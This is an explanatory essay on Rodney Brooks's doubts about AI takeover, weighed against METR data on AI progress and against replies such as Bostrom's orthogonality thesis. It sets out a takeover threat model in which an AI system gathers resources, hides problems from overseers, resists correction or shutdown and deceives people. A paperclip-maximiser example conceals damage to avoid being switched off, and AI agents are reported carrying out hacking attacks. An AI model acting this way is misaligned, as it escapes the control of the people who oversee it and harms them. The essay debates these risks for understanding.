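# Roboticists who doubt AI catastrophe, and how Rodney Brooks's dated predictions have fared

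## Rodney Brooks and the roboticists' doubts about AI takeover

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence (AI) systems would gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Researchers disagree about how likely this is and how soon it could come. Some of the doubters are roboticists, and the best known of them is Rodney Brooks, an Australian-born professor emeritus at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human space travel, and promised to review it every New Year until 2050. A quarter of the way through, Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, judged that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though overall he had been a little too optimistic.

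The fear of a takeover starts from general AI, meaning a system able to do most of the mental work people do. Suppose that engineers build such a system and that it comes to outdo people at planning, persuasion and scientific work. Engineers train modern systems on examples and rewards instead of writing out their goals line by line, so the system may end up with aims they did not intend. Nearly any aim is easier to reach with more money, more computers and nobody able to interfere, so the system would have a reason to gather resources and to keep people from correcting it or switching it off. If it also plans better than the people watching it, it could hide the problem until they could no longer stop it. The argument does not assume malice or, in most versions, a robot body, because the system could act through computer networks and through people it pays or deceives.

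Brooks and the roboticists who share his view think this story assumes abilities that machines are far from having. They argue that acting in the physical world is hard, and that a system that writes fluent text may be unable to open an unfamiliar door. New technology also spreads slowly, usually taking decades to go from a laboratory success to wide use. And observers overestimate progress because, when they see a machine do one thing well, they assume it can do everything a person with that skill could do, a mistake Brooks listed among seven in a 2017 essay on predicting AI. He does not claim that machines will never have minds, but he labels a robot that understands human existence as well as a six-year-old "not in my lifetime", meaning he does not expect it before 2050.

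### Brooks's career and his business interests

Brooks started a master's degree in machine learning in Australia in January 1976. He then moved to Stanford's AI laboratory, took his doctorate in 1981 and joined the MIT faculty in 1984. He directed the MIT AI Lab from 1997 to 2003, according to Wladawsky-Berger's innovation blog (2025), and was then the founding director of its successor, the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), until 2007.

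He started companies throughout. Those he lists in the slides for his talk *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (Brooks, 2025) include IS Robotics, which he co-founded in 1990 to make planetary rovers, and Artificial Creatures, a toy company from 1992. The two merged in 1997 to become iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In 2008 he started Rethink Robotics, which made factory robots he describes as "humanoid-ish", and in 2019 he started Robust.AI, where he is chief technology officer. He no longer has a role at iRobot. He left its management in 2008 and its board in 2011, according to the Los Angeles Times columnist Hiltzik (2026). The company filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, and the Chinese firm Shenzhen Picea Robotics absorbed it (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks*).

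Brooks's company, Robust.AI, sells Carter, a wheeled robotic cart for warehouses and factories. The companies that build humanoid robots (robots with a roughly human form, usually with arms and hands and often with legs) hope to do physical work in the same sort of building, and they draw on the same pool of investors. Brooks forecasts that humanoids' hands will stay "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, and that walking humanoids will stay too unsafe to work close to people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical system. Robust.AI has posted those forecasts on its own news page, under the title *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*. The commercial motive also shows in Brooks (2026), *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, where he describes the staff who help Waymo's driverless taxis and then says that his own firm's robots need no remote operators: "They just work."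 His forecasts about humanoids therefore need more outside checking than his other forecasts.

Brooks's commercial interest runs against his caution about the general pace of progress, since robot sellers gain when customers and investors expect robots to improve quickly. He told an industry audience in September 2025 that, although this was a golden age for putting robots to work, "Nirvana is not actually imminent." None of the companies on his list makes driverless taxis. He also changed his mind about humanoids, even though this undercut some of his own past work. Hiltzik recalls that in 1998, when Brooks was building humanoids with his students at MIT, he held that people would feel naturally at ease with human-shaped robots. Sales of warehouse carts don't seem to depend on whether a general AI might one day escape human control, although any robot maker benefits if the public is not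 frightened of robots.

Brooks also draws on his commercial experience. When he writes that real homes are hard for robots, he cites the 55 million cleaning robots that one of his companies has put in them.

### Situatedness and embodiment

The ideas behind Brooks's doubts are older than most of these companies. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, engineers at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a mobile robot that photographed its surroundings, turned the pictures into a description in formal logic, worked out a plan and carried it out. Brooks explains in *New Approaches to Robotics*, an article from about 1991, that Shakey could do this because its makers had prepared the rooms, which held only large painted blocks and wedges and had dark rubber baseboards marking where the walls met the floor. Robots of this type often took one to five minutes, or longer, per cycle of sensing,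 modelling, planning and acting.

From about 1984, Brooks and several other researchers dropped the central model of the world and built robots from many simple modules, each of which connected sensing directly to action. Brooks's first such robot, Allen, used sonar to avoid walls and moving people, while another layer of the same network chose a place to head for. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) defined two properties that these robots had and Shakey's successors lacked. A robot has *situatedness* if its current surroundings, rather than an abstract description of the world, directly influence its behaviour. It has *embodiment* if it experiences the world directly through a body, so that its actions immediately affect what it senses.

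A machine can have either property without the other. Brooks's early examples were an airline reservation system, which responds to thousands of requests a second but touches nothing, and an industrial spray-painting robot, which must correct for gravity but has no perception of the object it is painting. In the 2026 scorecard he gave four new ones, to cover every combination:

- A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers is neither situated nor embodied. It takes in two numbers, returns a third, and nothing else in the world makes any difference to it.
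- A robot flies through the air after someone has thrown it. Its only sensor measures its own motion, and it moves its limbs to cancel its spin until a net catches it. It is embodied, since its whole task consists of managing the inertia of its body, but it is not situated, because it has no information about its surroundings.
- A robot face with cameras, microphones and a synthetic voice talks with a person and adjusts its words, tone and expression to that person's speech and movements. Brooks calls it situated but "not really embodied": it has a physical presence, but no forces pass between it and its environment.
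- A warehouse cart steers around people and vehicles on its way to wherever the warehouse's software sends it. It responds safely if someone grabs it, and a light touch on its handle is enough to push it, however heavy the load. It is both situated and embodied. It is also Carter, his own company's product.

Brooks thinks that robots that work among people need both properties, and that much current research is losing one of them. In his slides, he says that the job in robotics is to decide which forces to apply and when, and to manage the kinetic energy of all the robot's parts, though newcomers suppose that it is to specify the robot's motions. He suspects that today's methods for training robots to walk and handle objects ignore those forces or try to cancel them out, and he calls the result "just apps with legs and arms".

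Whether intelligence needs a body is a separate dispute. Brooks argued in 1991 that researchers could properly test ideas about intelligence only by building complete agents that work in changing environments with real sensors. *Intelligence without Robots*, a published reply, argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and that operating systems or databases offer real environments in which experiments cost far less. Even if robots remain hard to build, the reply matters for the takeover argument. By Brooks's own definitions, a program that reads and changes live data on a network is situated, as his airline system was, and it can affect the world without robotic hands.

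### Easy for a child, hard for a robot

In the 1980s several researchers, including Brooks and Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, noticed that computers did well at some tasks thought to be difficult but struggled with some that seemed easy. The observation became known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) wrote that it was comparatively easy to make a computer play draughts or take an intelligence test like an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He still expected machines to overtake people.

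The usual explanation is evolutionary. As Brooks pointed out in 1991, human intelligence did not appear all at once. People share much of what underlies it with other animals. Seeing, balancing and grasping are very old abilities, and people use them without noticing how much work their brains are doing. Arithmetic and chess are recent and feel like effort, so they seem harder.

Brooks still sees the pattern in today's machines. He writes that children of three or four can walk around a cluttered house without damaging it, and that by four they can open a door with a kind of handle they have never seen before and close it safely behind them. Humanoid robots can dance and turn somersaults, but they do so on hard floors, after extensive practice for those exact conditions. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, draws the same contrast in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid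 Robots the End of Human Work?*, saying that robots can now run a half marathon faster than a person but are nowhere near human dexterity.

The paradox itself may be weaker than these examples suggest. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026) that nobody has tested it. He thinks it describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and doesn't help predict which problems will be easy or hard for AI. Brooks's own history of the field gives this view some support. In a 1948 paper, Alan Turing considered a machine with cameras, microphones and limbs, decided that building one would be a "tremendous undertaking", and recommended games and code-breaking partly because they needed little contact with the outside world. Researchers spent decades on chess before computers became good at it.

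Narayanan's objection is a reason not to treat the paradox as a law. It does not show that robots can open unfamiliar doors or support the expectation that superintelligence will come soon. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard, where he is a faculty associate, quotes him as saying that much of his writing rests on the idea that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth.

### Demonstration and deployment

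Brooks complains that the press and investors often treat a demonstration as if it were deployment. A demonstration shows that a machine can do something at least once, usually under conditions its makers chose, while deployment means use at scale by paying customers. In a 2018 interview, Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*, he cited a news story announcing that driverless cars had arrived in Tokyo. The story described one taxi that made four round trips a day on the same route, with a person in the driver's seat.

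Reliability accounts for much of the gap between the two. Brooks's rule of thumb is that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after the first lab demonstrations to work 99.9 per cent of the time, and about ten more years for each additional nine. A robot that does 500 jobs a day will fail about every two days at 99.9 per cent, every three weeks at 99.99 per cent, and once or twice a year at 99.999 per cent. Brooks thinks real work requires four, five or six nines, which would take 20 to 40 years by his rule. He bases the rule on long experience and gives no data to check it against.

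Customers and supply chains add further delays. Brooks's August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* separates four processes that people tend to treat as one. New research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Hype can build within months. Large-scale deployment typically takes 20 years or more even for software, which costs nothing to copy, and longer for hardware. For example, Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987. Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of continuous deployment. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks writes that one of his own research contributions took 30 years to begin to be practical.

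The software figure measures how long organisations take to change the way they work, not how fast a program can spread once written. The history may also be a poor guide if the pace is changing. In a comment on the August essay, a reader asked Brooks whether the cycles were getting shorter, perhaps taking ten years instead of 20 to 50. Brooks answered that every generation makes the mistake of thinking that "this time is different", and that there was no reason to assume it now. He offered no measurements of whether the cycles had shortened.

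Brooks's own scorecard includes at least one case, the growth in Falcon 9 launches, that went much faster than he expected. When he made his predictions, SpaceX had launched the rocket 46 times in eight years. By January 2026 the total was 582, a growth rate that Brooks puts at 38 per cent a year and calls very high for any complex technology. SpaceX was its own customer for about half of those launches, so for that half it did not have to wait for anyone else to change their habits.

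## Seven errors in predicting AI: the 2017 essay

On 7 September 2017, almost four months before he published his dated predictions, Brooks posted *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017), a long essay on seven ways of thinking that lead to mistaken forecasts. MIT Technology Review published a shorter version in October as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. Brooks was responding to a news story which claimed that robots would cut the number of grounds and maintenance workers in the United States from one million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years. He said that no robots were doing those jobs at the time. When a reader pointed out that robot lawnmowers for homes were already on sale, Brooks replied that mowing a private lawn was a very different job from keeping grounds.

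Brooks wrote the list to counter four expectations: that general AI is close, that AI will soon improve itself beyond human understanding (the "Singularity"), that very capable machines will pursue goals harmful to people, and that machines will come to hate people and destroy them. He thought all seven errors influenced all four expectations, and next to each error he marked the expectations it distorts most. He marked all four only for the first error, misjudging the short and the long run.

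### Amara's law

Roy Amara, a co-founder of the Institute for the Future, observed that people tend to overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. A new device surprises people, and they immediately imagine dramatic uses for it. It then disappoints them for years while engineers make it work and other people find uses nobody had planned.

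Brooks's example is GPS. The US military began launching the satellites in 1978 to place bombs precisely. It nearly cancelled the programme several times, first used it in war in 1991, and did not generally trust it until the early 2000s. By 2017 power companies were using the satellites' clocks to synchronise the American electricity grid, farmers were using GPS signals to decide which seed to plant in which part of a field, and Brooks's watch was using them to record which side of the street he ran on.

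Driverless cars support the first half of Amara's law. Brooks told Econlib in 2018 that many estimates had put them on the road in 2018, 2019 or 2020, and those dates passed without anything like the general replacement of drivers that people had imagined. The second half is harder to test because Amara did not say how long either run lasts, so when a technology is slow to arrive, believers can answer that the short run isn't over. Brooks thought people were probably underestimating AI in the long run too, and said the real question was how long the long run is. He offered the other six errors as reasons to think it is longer than most forecasters suppose, so his case for slow progress depends on them.

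### Imagining magic

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke wrote that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Brooks imagines bringing Isaac Newton forward in time to the chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge, and handing him an iPhone. Newton sees it play a film and church music, do sums and display his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. Because he does not know how it works, he cannot tell what its limits are. He would not guess that it needs recharging, and he might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold.

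Brooks thinks people talk about future AI in the same way. When he raises a difficulty, they tell him he does not understand how powerful it will be, and no evidence could count against that answer. Russ Roberts, who interviewed him for Econlib and largely agreed with him, said "they could be right". Brooks answered that every technology so far has had limits. That is true, but AI's limits may still be above human ability, as a chess program's are. Newton would also have missed some of the phone's real abilities. Brooks himself asks whether Newton would guess that he could use it to talk to people anywhere in the world.

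Brooks's charge of magic fits some forecasts less well now than in 2017. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the leaders of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes a chart of how long a task AI systems would be able to finish at each date. Anyone can compare such a chart with measurements, and critics have done so.

### Performance and competence

People are good at judging each other's abilities from small samples. If a stranger in a foreign city gives clear directions, it is reasonable to ask them how to pay for the bus too. Brooks argues that people make the mistake of judging machines the same way. He gives the example of a program that correctly labels a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park". A person who said that would also know what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far someone can throw it, and that a three-month-old baby cannot play, whereas the labelling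 programs of 2017 could only label more pictures.

This example is dated, since a chatbot that accepts images can now answer all of those questions. The mistake is still easy to make. In 2023 and 2024, chatbots that had passed simulated bar exams also miscounted the letters in short English words, which nobody would expect of a newly qualified lawyer.

By late 2026 the unevenness appeared in harder work. On 20 November METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had included tasks that call for judgment and have no automatic check. It asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. These details come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time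 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. According to the same account, the difference arises because developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding and works best in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers.

If someone sees a model solve a difficult programming problem and concludes that it could also choose a good research direction, they are therefore making the mistake Brooks described. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because many excellent programmers would also fail to design a test that METR's researchers wanted to use.

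### Suitcase words

Marvin Minsky used "suitcase words" for words that carry many different meanings, such as "learn". Learning to use chopsticks has little in common with learning a tune or the way around a city. When people hear that a machine has learned something, they imagine it learning as a person does and expect it to learn the next subject as easily. Brooks says the same of "play". The programs that beat the world's best players at chess in 1997 and Go in 2016 did not know they were playing a game, and could not have coped with a small rule change that a good human player would handle easily. He lists 22 such verbs, including "understand", "reason" and "write". He blames researchers, and even more their press offices, for announcing that a machine has done what the verb describes when it has done only one narrow instance of it.

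Part of Brooks's evidence no longer holds. He wrote that machine learning needed special data, special code and a custom-built learning structure for each new subject. Developers now train general-purpose models, and METR could give such models both programming tasks and philosophical arguments.

The words still mislead people, and METR's best-known measure, the "time horizon", is an example. It refers to how long tasks take people, though it sounds like the length of time a program can work by itself. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take skilled people four hours, and it may finish them in minutes. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported that readers had often misinterpreted METR's chart of these horizons because the measure is complicated.

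### Extrapolating exponentials

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, for instance by doubling each year. Brooks thinks many people expect technology in general to grow like this because computer chips did. In 1965 Gordon Moore, working from four data points, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. The doubling continued for 50 years, though the time it took gradually lengthened from one year to more than two. Brooks says it lasted because a chip only has to register whether an electrical charge is present, so engineers could keep halving the number of electrons until so few remained that quantum effects interfered.

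Exponential growth can stop because it hits a physical limit, as it did with chips, or because customers no longer want more. In other cases, the growth may only have looked exponential for a while. Brooks illustrates the loss of demand with a talk he gave to sponsors while raising money for his MIT laboratory. An iPod costing about $400 held 10 gigabytes in 2003, and capacity doubled every year to 160 gigabytes in 2007. Had the doubling continued, an iPod in 2017 would have held 160,000 gigabytes, but the largest iPhone on sale then held 256. Once an iPod could store anyone's whole music collection, customers had no reason to pay for more. The exact dates are uncertain because the magazine version of the essay starts the series in 2002 and omits 2005, but the doubling stopped in both versions. Brooks had believed in the growth himself. In *The Other Exponentials*, a 2004 column for the same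 magazine, MIT Technology Review, he used the iPod figures to advise readers to think through what such growth would bring.

Brooks put AI among the cases that had never been exponential. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had brought a sudden improvement, but researchers had worked on it for 30 years and nobody had predicted when it would succeed. He called it "an isolated event". He wrote that others might follow, but that no law governed how often.

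Measured progress since then has been much steadier than that description suggests. METR times people on a large set of tasks and finds the task length, or time horizon, at which a model succeeds 50 or 80 per cent of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts the 80 per cent horizon at a few seconds in early 2020 and four hours in early 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a more than thousandfold increase in six years. On METR's original chart the horizon doubled about every four months. The November update puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information.

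The Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models from the research organisation Epoch AI, has also risen steadily for years. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. Anyone who read Brooks in 2017 and expected occasional jumps separated by long gaps was badly misled.

Brooks also argued that AI had no underlying process, like the shrinking of components on a chip, to keep the growth going. One candidate now is the use of AI models to build better AI models. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and reported on 5 November 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused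 the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they attributed roughly 80 per cent of it to the use of AI, and stressed how uncertain that figure was.

There are good reasons for caution about this finding:

- Anthropic had the right to censor confidential material, and METR says it removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The company was preparing to list its shares at the time.
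- The measure covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison.
- The acceleration is clear only if unreleased models are counted. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but notes that, on public models alone, one could argue that the rate of progress had not changed apart from a single jump.
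- Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

METR also looked for the kind of obstacles Brooks meant when he wrote about physical limits. It saw no evidence of a significant obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data in the following 12 months. But its researchers had changed their minds about possible obstacles several times during the investigation, and they were not confident in this conclusion.

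Brooks's warning is more useful for interpreting the curves. METR usually assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly harder for the models than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a model improved at a constant pace, its horizon would grow quickly up to about 30 minutes, and then its progress would appear to slow down.

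METR's measurements of human time are uncertain too. For some tasks it had only a few successful human attempts to average, and for others no person succeeded and it had to estimate the time. The blogger ErnestScribbler included these uncertainties in the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

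The largest reservation is that models' time horizons appear much shorter on real work. In 2026 OpenAI and Google published figures on how often their models succeed at tasks set by their own staff. Naam estimates that the models reach 80 per cent success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools the model used. Horizons estimated from the Epoch index are 41 times higher than Google's figure and 33 times higher than OpenAI's. A gap of up to tenfold was expected, because METR's times come from generally skilled programmers and a specialist can be much faster. The *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

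How much this matters depends on whether the gap is closing. A hundredfold difference is about seven doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, real work would reach the scenario's present figure in about two years. Naam replies that real work is not improving that fast. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario or METR's trend implied. Four months of data from one company cannot settle the question, and Google has published figures for only one period.

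Brooks has since given an example of growth that really is exponential but still far from its goal. Quantum computers might one day break the encryption used on the internet by finding the prime factors of very large numbers. In the January 2026 scorecard, Brooks notes that researchers had factored a 4-bit number by 2001 and a 35-bit number by late 2024. The number factored doubled in size 31 times in 23 years, but the smallest numbers in commercial use have 1,024 bits. Brooks guessed that reaching that size could take another 500 years, but at the rate he gives it would take more than 700.

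### Hollywood scenarios

Many science fiction films change one thing about the world and leave the rest alone. In *Bicentennial Man* a humanoid robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper. In *Blade Runner* the detective uses a coin-operated payphone to call a robot almost indistinguishable from a human. Brooks thinks that people who fear superintelligent machines make the same mistake by imagining one arriving in today's world. He expects machines to become capable gradually. Long before there are murderous machines, he writes, there will be annoying ones and then grumpy ones, and people will have changed both the machines and the world around them.

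The events of 2026 partly fit this. AI agents carried out several high-profile hacking attacks, well short of a catastrophe, and people responded. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a voluntary global slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. Brooks was right that warnings would come first, but he did not allow for disagreement about how to respond to them.

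He also assumed that society would have much experience with each generation of machines before the next arrived. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released when METR reported on them, so almost nobody outside the company had experience with its most capable systems. If abilities double every few months, people also have much less time to adjust than Brooks imagined.

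### Speed of deployment and the four time scales

Brooks argues that people in the software industry wrongly expect the physical world to change as fast as software. A website such as Facebook can update its software almost hourly because withdrawing a faulty update costs very little, but expensive equipment stays in use for decades. The US Air Force introduced the B-52H bomber in 1961 and in 2017 planned to fly it until at least 2040. Factories control their machinery with programmable logic controllers, introduced in 1968 to replace electrical relays, and engineers still program them as though they were networks of 24-volt relays. A major manufacturer of this equipment told Brooks that it aimed for three software upgrades every 20 years. He concluded that people would be worrying about physical wiring for decades to come, and so dismissed the idea of an AI that seizes the world's resources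 to make paper clips.

Brooks estimated in 2017 that driverless cars might need four to six decades from the first motorway demonstration in 1987, or until some time between 2027 and 2047. By August 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a number he still considers tiny compared with the number of cars in the city.

His August 2026 essay on the four time scales is a fuller version of the same argument. The January scorecard had already distinguished the four speeds. In the August essay, Brooks gives each of them a history:

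- **Research ideas.** Two scientists published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943. The type used in today's neural networks dates from 1960, deep learning overtook other methods of labelling images in 2012, and large language models (neural networks trained to predict text) came about a decade later. Once an idea works in the laboratory there is often a "gold rush", with major improvements every six months or so, and people mistake this for the normal pace.
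- **Hype.** In mid-2025 no San Francisco bus carried an advertisement for AI agents. A year later almost every bus with an AI advertisement had one about agents.
- **Deployment at scale.** Bell Labs began developing the Unix operating system in 1969, and commercial versions were on sale 15 years later, but Microsoft Windows became the dominant system. Programmers began work on Linux, a free version, in 1991. Every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. It now runs most of the computers behind online services and billions of mobile devices.
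- **Reshaping the economy.** Brooks's examples from the 20th century are domestic electricity, commercial air travel and container shipping.

Brooks writes that, after the 1987 talk, self-driving cars did not seem practical to most people until the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government competition, in 2007. He first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012, which took him onto a motorway and back. The night before he wrote the essay, he took a Waymo home, and it dropped him somewhere else after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

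Brooks chose these cases himself, and other changes happened faster. A reader of the 2017 essay objected that cars had replaced horse-drawn carriages in less than two decades. Brooks replied to the reader's wider point about risk and did not discuss the carriages.

The delays he describes also depend on who has to change. Linux spread slowly partly because thousands of businesses had to be persuaded to rebuild their systems around it. Anthropic's researchers use the models they make in their own work, so they do not have to wait for anyone else. Employees there told METR that AI still contributes to research mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Slow deployment is a strong reason to doubt that robots will soon take over most physical work, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI could speed up AI research, which happens in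 a few companies and mostly on computers.

### Whether the list catches sceptics

In 2017 one of Brooks's readers pointed out that Amara's law applies to people who expect too little as well as to those who expect too much. A technology that disappoints at first and later exceeds expectations, as GPS did, behaves much like an exponential curve, which starts slowly and then rises faster than people predicted. So the first error on Brooks's list, which drew on Amara's law, seemed to support the exponential reasoning that the fifth rejected.

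In the essay, Brooks himself underestimated how quickly AI would improve. He wrote that no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student could after a month of a first programming course, and that AI was therefore a long way from being better than people at writing AI. This was a fair description of 2017, but nine years later the best models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person days. People can still argue about whether the models understand the code, because "understand" is a suitcase word, but Brooks had used the claim to judge how soon programs could do such work.

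Another reader asked whether heavy investment in AI might speed up progress, as it had in the space race. Brooks answered that deep learning was only a small part of what general AI would need, and that the investment might even slow progress by drawing researchers away from the next big idea. Today's language models came out of deep learning. The paper that introduced their design had appeared in June 2017, three months before the essay, and Brooks has since acknowledged that he did not foresee what would come of it. He had remarked that he should be wary of another of Clarke's laws, which holds that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, he is very probably wrong.

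Confusing performance with competence can also make people too sceptical of AI. If a chatbot miscounts the letters in a word, they may conclude that it cannot do mathematics, which would be a sensible guess about a person. But machines have a different pattern of strengths, so failing at an easy task is as poor a guide to their other abilities as succeeding at a hard one.

Brooks ends the essay by advising readers to check any prediction about AI or robotics against the list, and says that in his experience "one can always find two or three or four" of the errors. That makes the list a weak test, because if every prediction contains some of the errors, including predictions that turn out to be right, finding them does little to help readers decide which to believe. A forecaster can also extrapolate carelessly from a curve and still predict the outcome correctly.

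## The argument that a machine takeover is remote, and the replies

The seven errors are reasons to distrust other people's forecasts, but Brooks has also argued directly that AI will not turn on humanity. He made the argument in a November 2014 post for Rethink Robotics, which Robohub also published as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), and again in the 2017 essay. It rests mostly on three premises, though he did not number them. He holds that a machine able to subvert society would understand the harm it was doing, that dangerous machines will arrive gradually enough for people to adapt, and that a takeover would need physical abilities that machines lack.

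### What Brooks claimed in 2014 and 2017

In 2014, several well-known people in technology who did not work on AI warned about malevolent machines. Brooks told them to relax. He thought it was a mistake to worry about anyone developing malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years", and called such worry fear mongering and an immense waste of time.

Brooks thought a takeover was remote mainly because recent advances had not given machines intentions. Deep learning could train a program to pick out pictures of cats, but the program had no goals and could not explain its answers or work out what would follow if they were false. Brooks suggested that the Roomba might have more intention than any other robot then in use. It came out on schedule, found its way around moved furniture, and circled over a dirty patch until its sensors no longer picked up the sound of grit. But it treated people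 as obstacles, and its software did not represent houses or the people who make the dirt. The Robot Report quoted Brooks as saying, in a video from his years at Rethink, "None of our AI systems have any intentionality."

Brooks wrote that a successfully malevolent AI would need to understand the world directly, have hands or other tools that could outdo people's, and understand people deeply enough to outwit them. He expected each of these to be much harder than making an aircraft land on a branch as a bird does. Engineers had only recently managed that, more than a century after the first winged flying machines, and they had needed new mathematics as well as faster computers. He thought the three abilities would take "most likely, centuries", and that with spectacular luck the next 30 years might produce AI with the intentionality of a lizard.

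Brooks's figure of centuries is a guess. In the same post he called the time scale of AI "a completely open question". He also cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worries about the dangers he was dismissing. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions, going back to 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions did not differ from other people's, and forecasters strongly tended to place the event 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that forecasters guess. That conclusion applies to his own forecast too, and it gives no more reason to rule out early dates than late ones.

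By 2017 Brooks was claiming less. In *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, an essay from the same series as the one on the seven errors, he wrote that for the next few decades no AI system would have any internal understanding of what "benevolent" and "malevolent" mean. The danger he took seriously was people using AI for malevolent purposes. He accepted that general AI is possible in principle, since otherwise he would not have gone into the field, but suspected that humans might not be clever enough to build it.

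Brooks's (2017) essay on the seven errors deals separately with machines whose goals conflict with ours and machines that hate us. He allowed that some version of the first could come true, and called the second "even wronger". The magazine version, quoted in Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make* (2017), was blunter and listed AI with values different from ours, which might try to destroy us, among "things that are not going to happen". Most researchers who fear a takeover worry about conflicting goals, not hatred, so his case against conflicting goals matters more.

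### Premise 1: a machine able to subvert society would understand the harm

The standard example of a conflicting goal is a machine that makes paper clips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of a takeover, imagines someone giving a machine the single goal of making as many paper clips as possible. In the version told in The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, the machine becomes far more capable than people but "never develops human values", and starts turning all kinds of ordinary material into paper clips.

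Brooks answered that no such program could exist in the real world. He argued that to reach its goal against human resistance, it would have to be smart enough to invent ways of subverting society. A program that smart would necessarily understand the problems it was causing for the people who had set the goal. He did accept that machines sometimes pursue badly chosen goals. After he buys an airline ticket, for example, websites show him advertisements for flights to the same city. He attributed this to a poorly designed scoring rule, not to great intelligence.

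This argument has some force. A passenger who tells a taxi driver to hurry expects the driver to know not to drive on the pavement. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so a much more capable successor would presumably predict that people do not want to be turned into paper clips.

Bostrom's answer is the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. To see why, suppose a machine must choose between plan A, which yields 1,000 paper clips and harms nobody, and plan B, which yields 1,100 and ruins a town. One component predicts the outcome of each plan, and another ranks the outcomes by the number of paper clips alone, so the machine chooses B.

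Even if the machine could forecast every injury and every protest in the town, it would still choose B, because it would still rank plans by the number of clips. The extra knowledge matters only where it affects that number. For instance, if the machine predicts that angry residents will switch it off, it will rank a plan that conceals the damage above one that does not. In this model, a machine "cares" about a harm if the harm counts against a plan in the ranking, and better understanding will not make that happen.

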